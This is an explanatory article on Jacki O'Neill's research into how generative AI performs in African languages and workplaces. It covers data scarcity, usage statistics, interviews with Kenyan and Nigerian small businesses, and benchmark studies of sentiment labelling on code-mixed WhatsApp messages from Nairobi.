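# Jacki O'Neill on generative AI, large language models and African languages

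## Jacki O'Neill and the argument that generative AI may widen global inequality

Jacki O'Neill is a computer scientist from Plymouth, England, and the founding director of Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi, a laboratory in Kenya. She and her colleagues study how well generative AI works in African languages and workplaces. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or speech on request. O'Neill thinks it could help many people whom earlier computing left out. She also thinks its benefits will fall unevenly, and may deepen inequality between world regions, unless developers build and test it with the people who will use it.

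In a 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast, a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, O'Neill described her roundabout route into the field: a psychology degree at Manchester, a job in the city's libraries, a master's in computing, and a PhD that introduced her to ethnography. She uses the word to mean following people around while they work and watching in detail what they do and where they get stuck. She thinks interviews alone miss too much because people rarely report difficulties they meet every day. At Xerox, for example, she helped investigate an expensive colour printer that drew constant complaints. She and her colleagues found that print-shop staff and graphic designers judged colour by eye and could not use the colour-management system as its makers intended. An engineer who came along had spent ten years on a better algorithm for the system, and concluded that this had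 been the wrong problem to work on.

She later worked in India for Xerox and then for Microsoft Research. She pitched Microsoft the idea of a laboratory in Africa, got the funding in March 2020 and moved to Nairobi that September. According to her official Microsoft Research biography, *Jacki O'Neill*, the laboratory's computer scientists, engineers and designers aim to build safe AI that works across languages and cultures, starting from real problems and working with African partners. In 2026 SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on computer-human interaction, gave her its Societal Impact Award.

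### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. How well it handles a language depends heavily on how much of that language was in its training text. Most African languages, including some with millions of speakers, are low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text or recorded speech from which a model can learn. Developers can try to make up for the lack of data by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

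Ordinary conversation in Nairobi is difficult for language technology to process. People there often code-mix, switching between two or more languages within one message or turn of conversation. Young Kenyans also use Sheng, a fast-changing urban slang that blends Swahili, English and other local languages. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text, has to handle this mixing and local accents at the same time.

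O'Neill also uses two terms of her own. The "data divide" is the disadvantage of people whose languages and knowledge are poorly represented in training data. Her goal is "globally equitable AI", which is AI designed to work well across regions, languages and cultures.

### The keynote of June 2024

O'Neill's *Keynote: Building Globally Equitable AI*, a talk for the Microsoft Research Forum, starts from the optimistic premise that if people can ask a computer for what they want in ordinary language, they no longer need to know which application does what, and a phone will work as well as a desktop computer. The people with the most to gain are therefore those whom computing has served worst, many of whom live in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). They also face the most obstacles.

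Some of those obstacles come from the traditional digital divide, which O'Neill describes as having three levels: access to digital technology, the skills and knowledge to use it effectively, and the ability to turn that use into results people want. AI adds three more divides. The first, which she calls the AI divide, concerns the social and economic conditions that determine who gets to create, deploy and benefit from AI. The data divide covers both the training text and the human labelling and feedback that shape a model afterwards. The third divide is in computing power, because building and running large models requires many expensive processors.

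O'Neill thinks conversational AI narrows the older divide, but only in some ways. It helps most with skills, because a small firm that could never have hired a machine-learning specialist can now use an off-the-shelf tool. It improves access only partly. Many tools run on a smartphone but use up mobile data, while developers are building some health and farming services that work on basic handsets without using the user's mobile data. She said it was too early to be definite about results, although small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria had found the tools useful for tasks such as writing emails in English.

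She said the three newer divides remain. She spent most of the talk on data, because most training data comes from the English-speaking Global North, which limits both the information models have about Africa and how well they handle its languages. She concluded from this that generative AI was likely to "compound existing systemic inequalities".

That last step depends on an unstated premise about relative gains. A tool can help a firm in Nairobi and still widen the gap if it helps the firm's competitors in Europe or America more. O'Neill supported the first part of this with examples of success and the second with examples of failure, but she gave no measurements of how much anyone gained. She spoke of a risk of compounding inequality early in the talk and of a likelihood by the end, but her evidence better supports calling it a risk. Her view of the remedy is also a judgement rather than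 a finding. She doubts that fine-tuning a model, or giving it documents to consult as it answers, will work well unless developers design for diverse settings from the beginning.

### The Nairobi workshop and its white paper

O'Neill had already helped to organise a workshop on these questions in Nairobi on 3 November 2023, which led to the white paper *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024). Her co-organisers were Winnie Karanu of Microsoft Philanthropies, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and the company Lelapa AI, Wesley Rosslyn Smith, also of the University of Pretoria, Barbara Glover of the African Union's development agency NEPAD, Charity Wayua, Matthew Grollnek of the Mastercard Foundation and Anne Makena of Oxford University.

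A different group of contributors wrote each of the four main chapters, so the paper's recommendations are not necessarily O'Neill's. The chapters' figures also differ, with the introduction counting well over 1,000 African languages and the chapter on workers more than 3,000. However, the introduction shares whole sentences with O'Neill's keynote, and the workers' chapter cites the keynote for its evidence on small businesses. The paper is good evidence that African researchers and policy people share her worry, but it does little to show that the worry is correct.

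The macroeconomics chapter gives more detail on the AI divide. Its contributors reached no consensus on what will happen, but described one scenario in which only the largest firms, mostly from the global North, use AI intensively and African countries come to depend on them for it. The jobs chapter disputes forecasts, including one from the International Monetary Fund, that AI will reach African economies late because so many people farm or work informally. Its contributors argue that any business with a phone and a data bundle can already use a free AI tool, so disruption may come sooner than predicted and be concentrated in the big cities. They want an "Africa-led and Africa-owned" research agenda to study the effects sector by sector, with social scientists as well as engineers.

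The workers' chapter departs furthest from the usual talk of office productivity in its discussion of informal work. According to the chapter, 85.8% of employment in Africa is in the informal sector, which includes street vendors, taxi drivers, hairdressers and repair shops. The contributors recommend tools that help these workers build their businesses and create jobs instead of merely saving labour, and models small enough to run on basic phones or over text messages. They also want worker collectives that would give informal workers some of the bargaining power that unions give formal ones.

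The same chapter also discusses data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over who collects its data, who owns it, and who gets credit and payment. The contributors compare the free use of African data with the export of raw materials, and point to Te Hiku Media, whose model aims to let indigenous communities keep control of their data. Sovereignty can conflict with closing the data divide, because the quickest way to make existing models better at, say, Luo or Yoruba is to give their developers as much text and speech as possible, and sovereignty rules exist partly to stop people doing that on poor terms. The chapter leaves open whether African data should go into Northern models at all or into separate ones built in Africa.

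### Measuring who uses AI

The broadest figures on whether the Global South is missing out on AI come from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, a separate team at O'Neill's own employer. In *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. They took anonymised usage records from Microsoft products and scaled them to account for device access and phone use. The scaling probably matters most where few people own a computer, so the estimates for much of Africa are likely to be among the less reliable.

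Microsoft now updates the numbers regularly. The first three rows below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row is from the 21 September 2026 edition, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). The ratios and the final gap are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
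|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter each group's figure rose by about 5% of its starting level. When a technology takes off earlier in rich countries, the gap in percentage points grows for some time even if poorer countries later catch up, so four measurements over little more than a year are too few to show whether this gap will close.

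The claim about language comes from a separate analysis, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, by Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025). They reasoned that if LLMs perform poorly in a language, its speakers will find them less useful and adopt them more slowly. They used a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages to sort languages into three tiers, and gave each country the tier of its dominant language. In the raw figures for 2025, 9.9% of people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

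Much of that difference has nothing to do with language, since the first group is also poorer. To adjust for this, the researchers used a regression that weights the comparison countries to resemble the low-resource ones in income per head, electricity access, internet access and age structure. Their main estimate is that 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, instead of 10.0%. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8. Microsoft's headline figure of "20%" is this gap as a share of the 10.0% baseline, with an interval of 4% to 38%.

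The effect probably exists, but its size is very uncertain. Two of the three alternative methods the researchers tried gave intervals that barely include zero, as did the main method on 2024 data. The researchers found no significant change between the two years.

The country labels are a bigger problem for anyone interested in O'Neill's work. Misra and colleagues classify Kenya and Nigeria as high-resource countries, and South Africa and Tanzania as low-resource ones. They also put Indonesia in the low-resource group, although they list Indonesian among the middle tier of languages. They acknowledge that multilingual populations make countries hard to classify, and report that other sorting rules gave similar or larger gaps. If Kenya and Nigeria belong with the disadvantaged countries, counting them as high-resource would make the language effect look smaller than it is.

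The correlation shows that countries with low-resource languages use AI less than countries that are similar in four respects. Those four do not include schooling, digital skills or the price of mobile data, any of which could account for part of the 2.1 points. The researchers' claim that better training data is "the only solution" goes well beyond what a regression could establish. User counts are also a poor measure of results, O'Neill's third level, because a person who gets a useless answer counts the same as one who gets a good one.

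### Language, or phones and electricity?

The rival explanation is that people in poorer countries use less AI because they lack devices, affordable data and reliable power. On present figures, this explains more of the gap than language does. The raw gap in the language study was 11.4 points, and less than a fifth of it remained after adjusting for income, infrastructure and age. Microsoft attributes the North-South gap to electricity, internet access and digital skills. It estimates that 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Zambia, which is on the low-resource list, is a starker example. Resultsense (2025), in a second-hand summary of Microsoft's first diffusion report, reports that 12% of Zambians use AI, but 34% of those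 with internet access do.

The white paper supports the same view. It cites an industry estimate that 348 million people in Africa have no internet-enabled phone, and notes that five of the ten most expensive countries for mobile data are African. Its list of workers whom generative AI does not reach covers people without smartphones or data, people with limited literacy, people in rural areas and people who have never heard of the tools, but does not mention language.

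O'Neill would not dispute much of this, since access is the first level of her own account. The disagreement is about how much access explains, and about what happens once people are online. The better evidence that language matters comes from Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan, and Microsoft credits the rise partly to models that had become much better in local languages. Electricity and internet access cannot have changed much in those countries in under a year, which removes the main confounder in the cross-country comparison. However, new image tools also arrived during this period, and Japan introduced national AI policies.

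Five of the fifteen fastest-growing countries, including Laos and Mongolia, are on the low-resource list, and none of the fifteen is in Africa. Laos's place among them is unexpected because Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had named it, along with Malawi, as a country where language holds back adoption. Models may have improved in Lao, or language may never have been the main obstacle there. The benchmark Microsoft uses to show progress outside English cannot be used to test either explanation, because Lao is not among its fourteen languages. Swahili and Yoruba are included, but Microsoft shows only the average across all fourteen.

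## How scarce African data leads to errors of language and of knowledge

O'Neill's data divide begins with how little text exists online in African languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) measured this scarcity in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, written for Masakhane, a pan-African community of language-technology researchers. Only 53 African languages have an active Wikipedia, and together these hold less than 5% of all Wikipedia articles, while German alone has 4.6%. In FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training multilingual models, African languages make up less than 0.5% of over 4 billion documents, while Russian makes up 13.3%. The collection excludes English, so the full imbalance is larger.

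The amount of text in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. Hausa has more than 70 million speakers but still counts as low-resource. In African Business' *Not lost in translation*, Jan Buys, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, describes a cycle that sustains the shortage: languages that dominate the internet get better AI tools, so people use those languages more online, which produces more training data. *Where Are We?*, by Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, traces the shortage to government policies that favoured foreign languages. *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* also notes that a lot of African knowledge is oral or exists only on paper.

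Models are trained on only some of the text that exists. According to the white paper, OpenAI declared only four African languages in the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model: Swahili, Afrikaans, Kinyarwanda and Igbo. Public web collections are only a rough guide to what newer models learn from, because the companies that build those models may have more or better text, as Azime and colleagues acknowledge.

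### How thin data weakens a model

An LLM learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, called a token, and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. Most English words appear thousands of times in its training text, in different settings, but a Wolof word may appear only a handful of times, too few for the model to learn how people use it. The choice of tokens adds to the difficulty, because developers usually choose them by how often they occur in the training text. A common English word may therefore be one token, while a word in a rarely seen script breaks into many.

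Azime and colleagues suspect that this explains an odd result for Amharic, which has its own script. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones, but its Amharic translations were much worse. A model can often identify a topic from a few words it recognises, but to translate it must write whole, correct sentences. The researchers also prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o in many languages and checked which language it replied in. It replied reliably in Swahili, but in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often refused, misinterpreted the prompt or switched to English.

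To test the link between data and performance directly, researchers ranked 14 African languages by how much text each has in FineWeb2 and by GPT-4o's performance in each relative to English. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. This fits O'Neill's account, although 14 languages is a very small sample and the researchers attribute Yoruba's poor translation score to known faults in the test data. Languages with more text also tend to get more attention from developers in other ways, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the text.

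### The knowledge problem

A Kenyan lawyer who writes to ChatGPT in English avoids these difficulties but may still get a bad answer. O'Neill calls this AI's "knowledge problem" and thinks it matters as much as the language problem, though researchers have studied it less.

Errors of knowledge have a similar cause to errors of language, because a model learns facts, like grammar, through repetition. All the English text in its training data helps it write good English, but only the few documents that mention a particular Kenyan statute help it learn what that statute says. Unless later training has taught it to answer "I don't know", the model will respond to a question about the statute with a guess, written as fluently as a fact and perhaps pieced together from the far more numerous documents about American law. O'Neill therefore expects more hallucination (confident invention) on subjects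 that are rare in the data. The white paper adds that much of the existing material comes from development agencies and foreign universities, and so is "about Africa rather than from Africa".

Errors of language and errors of knowledge need different training data to fix. Swahili translations of American textbooks would improve a model's Swahili but not its knowledge of Kenya. Kenyan law reports would add that knowledge, but they are in English and so would not improve its Swahili.

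### What small businesses reported

O'Neill's examples come from interviews that Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues published in full more than two years after the keynote, in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). O'Neill, the paper's fourth author, joined a few of the interviews but did not help code the transcripts.

Between July and October 2023, the researchers held 21 interviews with 27 people, 18 in Kenya and nine in Nigeria, from 21 businesses with fewer than 250 employees. They recruited through LinkedIn, WhatsApp groups, professional associations and personal referrals, and accepted only people who had used generative AI for work at least three times a week over the previous six months. The interviews were in English and lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and some participants demonstrated how they used the tools. The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes. A study like this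 can show how keen early users worked but not how common any problem was, and it probably missed people who work mainly in local languages.

Participants valued the tools most for drafting. One legal advocate asked how to tell a client that his fees were four months late without sounding rude, and O'Neill said that nearly all the businesses that had to chase payments used AI in this way. A sales manager with dyslexia used ChatGPT for most emails, then edited them to "sound like me". A financial consultant said that two-hour jobs now took 30 or 40 minutes. An architectural designer said that reaching ten strong ideas now took one session instead of two or three.

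The tools did worse when the work concerned Africa. One Kenyan lawyer complained that answers cited people in the United States even when the question specified Kenyan law and Kenyan authors had written on the subject. A partner in a law firm said that a tool with internet access had missed a scanned court case that changed how a statute should be read. When a colleague asked for the creation story of the Meru, a Kenyan people, the tool gave a different version after each correction.

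Speech and image tools failed too. The head of an IT company cloned her voice for training videos and got a British accent, which she said took away her originality because "I'm not British; I'm Kenyan". The head of an outdoor recreation company asked for a picture of a Black hiker and got "a black face and white man's hair", while a request for a Kenyan landscape produced snow. O'Neill described some of the images as stereotyped and unusable. The head of the outdoor company paid for a tool for a month, then gave it up, partly because it could not pronounce local place names.

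These failures reduce the time saved, because somebody has to catch them. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this checking "release work", meaning whatever a person must do before a draft is safe to send to a client. At the law firm, a librarian checked legislation against the official gazette. Other participants ran the same prompt through three tools or went back to Google. The researchers did not time this work, so the speed gains that participants reported do not subtract the time spent checking.

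O'Neill blamed the failures on scarce training data. Abdulhamid and colleagues are more careful and write that their interviews cannot show what caused the errors. Their caution is justified, since the examples may have different causes. A British accent could come from the few voices a speech company recorded, and the missed court case looks like a failure of search, because software often cannot read a scan. ChatGPT users anywhere would recognize some of the complaints, such as invented references and dead links, and the study has no comparison group in Europe or America. The legal evidence is also narrow, because all seven legal participants came from one Kenyan firm and spoke in a single group interview. The interviews do show that the tools of 2023 failed these users on local matters. Scarce data is plausibly the main reason, but that inference is based on how the models work rather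 than on the interviews.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

O'Neill warned in the keynote that small changes to a prompt alter benchmark results. Asking a model to explain its answer can change its score, as can the choice of worked examples. In results compiled by Azime and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2% on multiple-choice knowledge questions in English, when guessing among four options would earn about 25%. The same model solved 97.6% of the English maths problems, so many of its answers to the knowledge questions were probably correct but in the wrong format for the scoring program. GPT-4.1's English reading score was also nearly 20 points below that of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. If the English scores are wrong, the measured gap between English and African languages is wrong too.

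Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory. This problem, known as contamination, could make the gap between English and other languages look larger or smaller, depending on whether the English questions or their translations leaked. O'Neill's colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratories in India and Africa examined it in MEGAVERSE, a set of tests covering 83 languages. O'Neill was not among its authors. MEGAVERSE also found that larger models performed better in low-resource languages, according to Microsoft Research Africa's *Bridging Language Divides in Generative AI*.

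The content of the questions matters more for O'Neill's argument than either of these problems. Developers make many African-language benchmarks by translating English ones, and a question about American law is still about American law after it is translated into Swahili. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be of no use to the Nairobi law firm.

Formal test questions also differ from the way people write. For *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) collected 2,170 written answers from Kenyans about their health, which included slang, loanwords and English. Models had to judge from each answer whether, for instance, the writer had high or low trust in doctors. The best language model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 0.71, and an English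 model in an earlier study of similar design scored 0.845. The size of the shortfall relative to English is uncertain because the two studies had different groups of respondents and the LLMs tested dated from 2024. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. O'Neill said GPT-4 handled code-mixed WhatsApp messages from Nairobi far better than its benchmark scores had suggested.

### How large the gap is now

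In 2024 O'Neill said that language models did not yet perform as well in African languages as in English. The best models now perform almost as well in the best-supported African languages as they do in English. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 34% |
| Earlier Claude models | 78–91% | 53–80% |
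| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The first row is calculated from accuracy figures that OpenAI published with GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic. The Yoruba and Hausa scores are about what guessing would produce. The current Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, and the older ones from an earlier version of that page that listed Claude Opus 4.1. The rows use three different sets of translated questions, so small differences between rows mean nothing. The improvement in Yoruba is probably too large for the change of questions to explain.

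Price now matters more. Many of the people O'Neill is concerned about use free or cheap tools, but Anthropic ran the current models at their maximum reasoning effort, which costs more than a quick answer. Even at that setting, its small model, Haiku, scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English.

*IrokoBench* (2024) tested models on reasoning, maths and general knowledge in 17 African languages. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a performance gap of 45% between English and the African languages. *IrokoBench* also found that the best open model, one that anyone can download and adapt, reached only 63% of GPT-4o's performance.

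More recent results come from a shortened version of the benchmark in *AfroBench* (2023), which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. In the African languages, it was nearly as good as in English at recognising what a user wanted (84.4 against 87.8) but much worse at maths (59.9 against 82.4). Gemma 3 27B, an open model, almost matched GPT-4.1 in English with 79.5 but averaged only 52.6 in the African languages, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build independent African models on open ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst at sorting texts by topic in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. Anthropic's table includes none of these three languages, so it does not show whether the newest models have caught up in them.

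Azime and colleagues also sorted languages by their readiness for AI safety testing, using web text, translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policy. Swahili is in the top group of 15. Luo, Kikuyu and Kamba, all spoken in Kenya, are in the third group, called "emerging". Nearly all of Africa's other languages are in a bottom group because the standard translation test does not cover them.

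None of these scores shows whether the knowledge problem has shrunk. Newer models have broader general knowledge, and many can search the web, so they probably make fewer mistakes about Kenya than the tools of 2023 did, but they still guess. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how often a model responds that it doesn't know instead of answering wrongly. The test was not about Africa, but a model that guesses when it lacks a fact will do so most often on subjects its training data barely covers.

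## Testing language models on WhatsApp messages from Nairobi

O'Neill remarked that GPT-4 handled WhatsApp messages from Nairobi better than its benchmark scores had suggested. The remark comes from a project with the University of Washington's global health department. The messages come from two groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements, each moderated by a medical facilitator. One group had 28 members aged 14 to 17 and produced 1,655 messages. The other had 27 members aged 18 to 24 and produced 4,901. Mondal, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Language Patterns and Behaviour of the Peer Supporters*, found that members wrote mostly in English, especially about medical matters, and used Swahili and Sheng for greetings and chat. They often mixed the three languages and added emojis and their own abbreviations.

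The aim was to flag negative messages for the facilitator. Mondal and colleagues, who included O'Neill, worried that too many negative messages would damage trust within a group. Because the messages are so sensitive, the researchers share them only on request. This makes the results hard for outsiders to check, but it also makes the messages unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### The project that stopped

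The researchers first tried XLM-R and mBERT, multilingual models much smaller than GPT-4, which they fine-tuned on half of the messages plus 1,500 outside examples. The best model had a precision of 0.14, meaning that about six in every seven messages it flagged as negative were not negative, and a recall of 0.42, meaning that it missed more than half of the negative messages.

Language explained only some of the model's errors. When the researchers gave the same model English translations of the messages, precision rose only to 0.17 and recall to 0.53, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 on English film reviews. They examined 293 errors and attributed 29% to language, meaning that the model got the translation right but the original wrong. Many of the rest involved questions, negation or missing context, and 16% were mistakes in the human labels.

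In her keynote, O'Neill said that even after fine-tuning, the best earlier models had done so badly that the team stopped work on the project. When GPT-4 arrived, the tools seemed possible again. This complicates part of her wider argument. Fine-tuning did fail, as she would expect, but the model that revived the project was a general one, not designed for Nairobi teenagers, and by her account its training data did not include Sheng. General progress therefore closed at least some of the gap without local development. It is unclear how much, because "possible again" is a judgement about prospects, and she added that models still made more mistakes on Sheng. Seeing the improvement also required local work, since Kenyan speakers first had to translate and label the messages.

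### Seven models and a misleading score

*Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Meta's Llama-2-70b, Google's Gemma-7b, and Mistral-7b and Mixtral-8x7b from the French company Mistral. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers dropped messages of fewer than three words, which left 3,719. They asked each model to label every message as positive, negative or neutral and to justify the label in up to 200 words.

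Mistral-7b, a small open model, came first, with GPT-4 close behind and Llama-2-70b last. The ranking used weighted F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for positive, negative and neutral messages, weighted by the number of messages in each class.

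The human annotators had labelled 3,501 messages neutral, 137 negative and 80 positive, so about 94% were neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 1 on neutral messages, which gives an F1 of 0.97. It would score zero on the other two classes, but they carry so little weight that its overall score would still be about 0.91. A program that correctly labelled every positive and negative message but labelled 15% of the neutral ones negative would score slightly lower, at about 0.90, even though it is the only one of the two that would be useful to the facilitator.

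Weighted F1 therefore favours a model that labels messages "neutral" when it fails to understand them. Mistral-7b identified neutral messages best, while GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did best on the rare negative ones. The negative messages also contained the least English. Only 24 of the 137 were purely in English, and about 11% of purely Swahili messages were negative, compared with 2% of purely English ones. A model that reads English well but Swahili badly would miss many of the negative messages, which were the ones the facilitator most wanted to see.

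### Reading the explanations

The researchers also read the models' justifications for 261 messages, chosen to include far more positive and negative ones than a random sample would. Millicent Ochieng, who knows the languages, analysed all 261. She and O'Neill then went through messages one by one, comparing each justification with the original, the human translation and the other models' answers. O'Neill had studied print shops in a similar way. Three other native speakers checked 15 of the messages and agreed with the findings.

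The reading showed that models often chose the right label after misunderstanding the message. "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje" is a question about how the meeting went. All seven models correctly labelled it neutral, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo understood the question. Mistral-7b described it as a Swahili greeting, and its label was still correct because greetings are neutral too. The paper prints four negative messages in full, and Mistral-7b labelled all four neutral. It translated "Mm nimeboeka acha ni lale gud 9t" (roughly "I'm bored, let me sleep, good night") as a statement about not having found something. GPT-4 got three of the four right. Four chosen examples cannot establish an error rate, but they show how a model could have the highest score in the table while mistranslating messages.

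GPT-4's one failure among them was "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", literally "If you are not in school, stay there". Ochieng and colleagues interpret it as a put-down telling people who are not in school to keep out of the discussion. None of the seven models identified the put-down. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo translated the words correctly but mislabelled the message because they treated it as neutral advice. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-70b and Gemma-7b got the label right for the wrong reasons. Llama-2-70b, for instance, read the message as expressing sadness that the school had closed. A score based on labels alone would rank these three models above GPT-4 on this message.

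The "right" label is open to doubt, because the team's next paper lists almost the same sentence among messages that people can read in more than one way, often but not always as sarcasm. GPT-4 was shown the message without the conversation around it, so its answer may have been a reasonable reading.

Another objection to the method is that a model's explanation may not reveal how it chose its label. Ochieng and colleagues accept this. They expected explanations and labels to be correlated, and found that they were, but did not claim that one caused the other. The objection matters less for translation. Gemma-7b translated a Sheng message meaning "I am not your friend" as "I am your best friend", which is wrong however the model chose its label. The researchers concluded that models that make such errors might still be useful for detecting sentiment, but less so for tasks that depend on exact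 meaning.

### New labels and a harder test

Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues relabelled the same chats for *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), with O'Neill again the last author. Two Kenyans aged 20 to 24 labelled 6,197 messages and agreed on 6,121, of which 4,574 were neutral, 1,196 positive and 351 negative. The neutral share fell from 94% to 75%, partly because the set now included short messages such as "Hahaha" and probably also because the new definition of "positive" was looser.

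The annotators disagreed on only 76 messages, which formed a separate ambiguous set. One saw "U can't see the future but God can" as a neutral remark, while the other saw it as reassurance. They agreed on almost 99% of messages, which is very high for such a subjective task. However, they had first labelled 100 examples together and then met regularly to resolve difficult cases, so the agreed set may contain messages that they initially read differently.

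The researchers tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-4, and had people and GPT-4 score a sample of the explanations. A faithful explanation had to reflect the message without inventing anything, and a culturally appropriate one had to take account of tone, mixed language and local expressions. The table gives results for the agreed messages. F1 is the simple average of the scores for the three classes, so always answering "neutral" would score only about 0.29.

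| Model | Average F1 | Faithfulness | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Mistral-7B again tied for the best F1, but this time its explanations were the least faithful. This result, based on a fairer average and more readers, supports the main finding of *Beyond Metrics*. Gemma-3-27B, which is also an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on both F1 and faithfulness, so openness alone does not account for Mistral-7B's less faithful explanations.

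The F1 scores for individual classes are harder to trust. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.98 on positive messages, 0.92 on negative ones and 0.75 on neutral ones, and these scores cannot all describe the same 6,121 messages. When a model mislabels a neutral message, it must call it positive or negative, which should lower the score for that class. Scores of 0.98 and 0.92 allow only about 130 errors involving neutral messages, and with so few errors the neutral score would have been about 0.99.

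One possible explanation is that the researchers scored each class separately, which would leave out false alarms. GPT-4-Turbo would then have labelled about 40% of neutral messages as positive or negative, and a facilitator would get far more false alarms than a score of 0.92 would normally mean. The models' low agreement fits this explanation. GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral-7B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Ochieng and colleagues attribute this to different "interpretive frameworks", but different thresholds for calling a message neutral would be enough to produce it. Because the scoring method is uncertain, the scores cannot be compared with the precision of 0.14 from 2022, and we don't know how much GPT-4 improved on the facilitator's actual problem.

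### What the missing answers mean

For the last test, GPT-4 rewrote the 1,547 positive and negative messages to reverse their sentiment. "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") became "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). A model that relies on a message's topic rather than its wording should fail on the reversed version.

Some models did not return a valid label for every message. Coverage is the share of messages that a model did label validly, and the researchers multiplied it by F1 to get "effective F1". The first column below gives effective F1 on the original messages, and the other columns are for the reversed messages.

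| Model | Effective F1, originals | Effective F1, reversed | Coverage, reversed | F1 on reversed messages answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.960 | 0.980 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.970 | 0.980 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.940 | 0.786 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.940 | 0.466 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 | 0.466 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.910 | 0.441 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
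| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.783 | 0.349 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.940 on the original messages to 0.466 on the altered ones entirely because of missing answers. Dividing 0.466 by its coverage of 0.476 gives 0.98, which matches the paper's coverage table. On the messages it answered, Gemma did as well as GPT-4 and better than it had done on the originals. Missing answers also explain the whole fall for Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B. Only Phi-4 answered nearly everything and got many labels wrong, mostly on messages that GPT-4 had changed from negative to positive.

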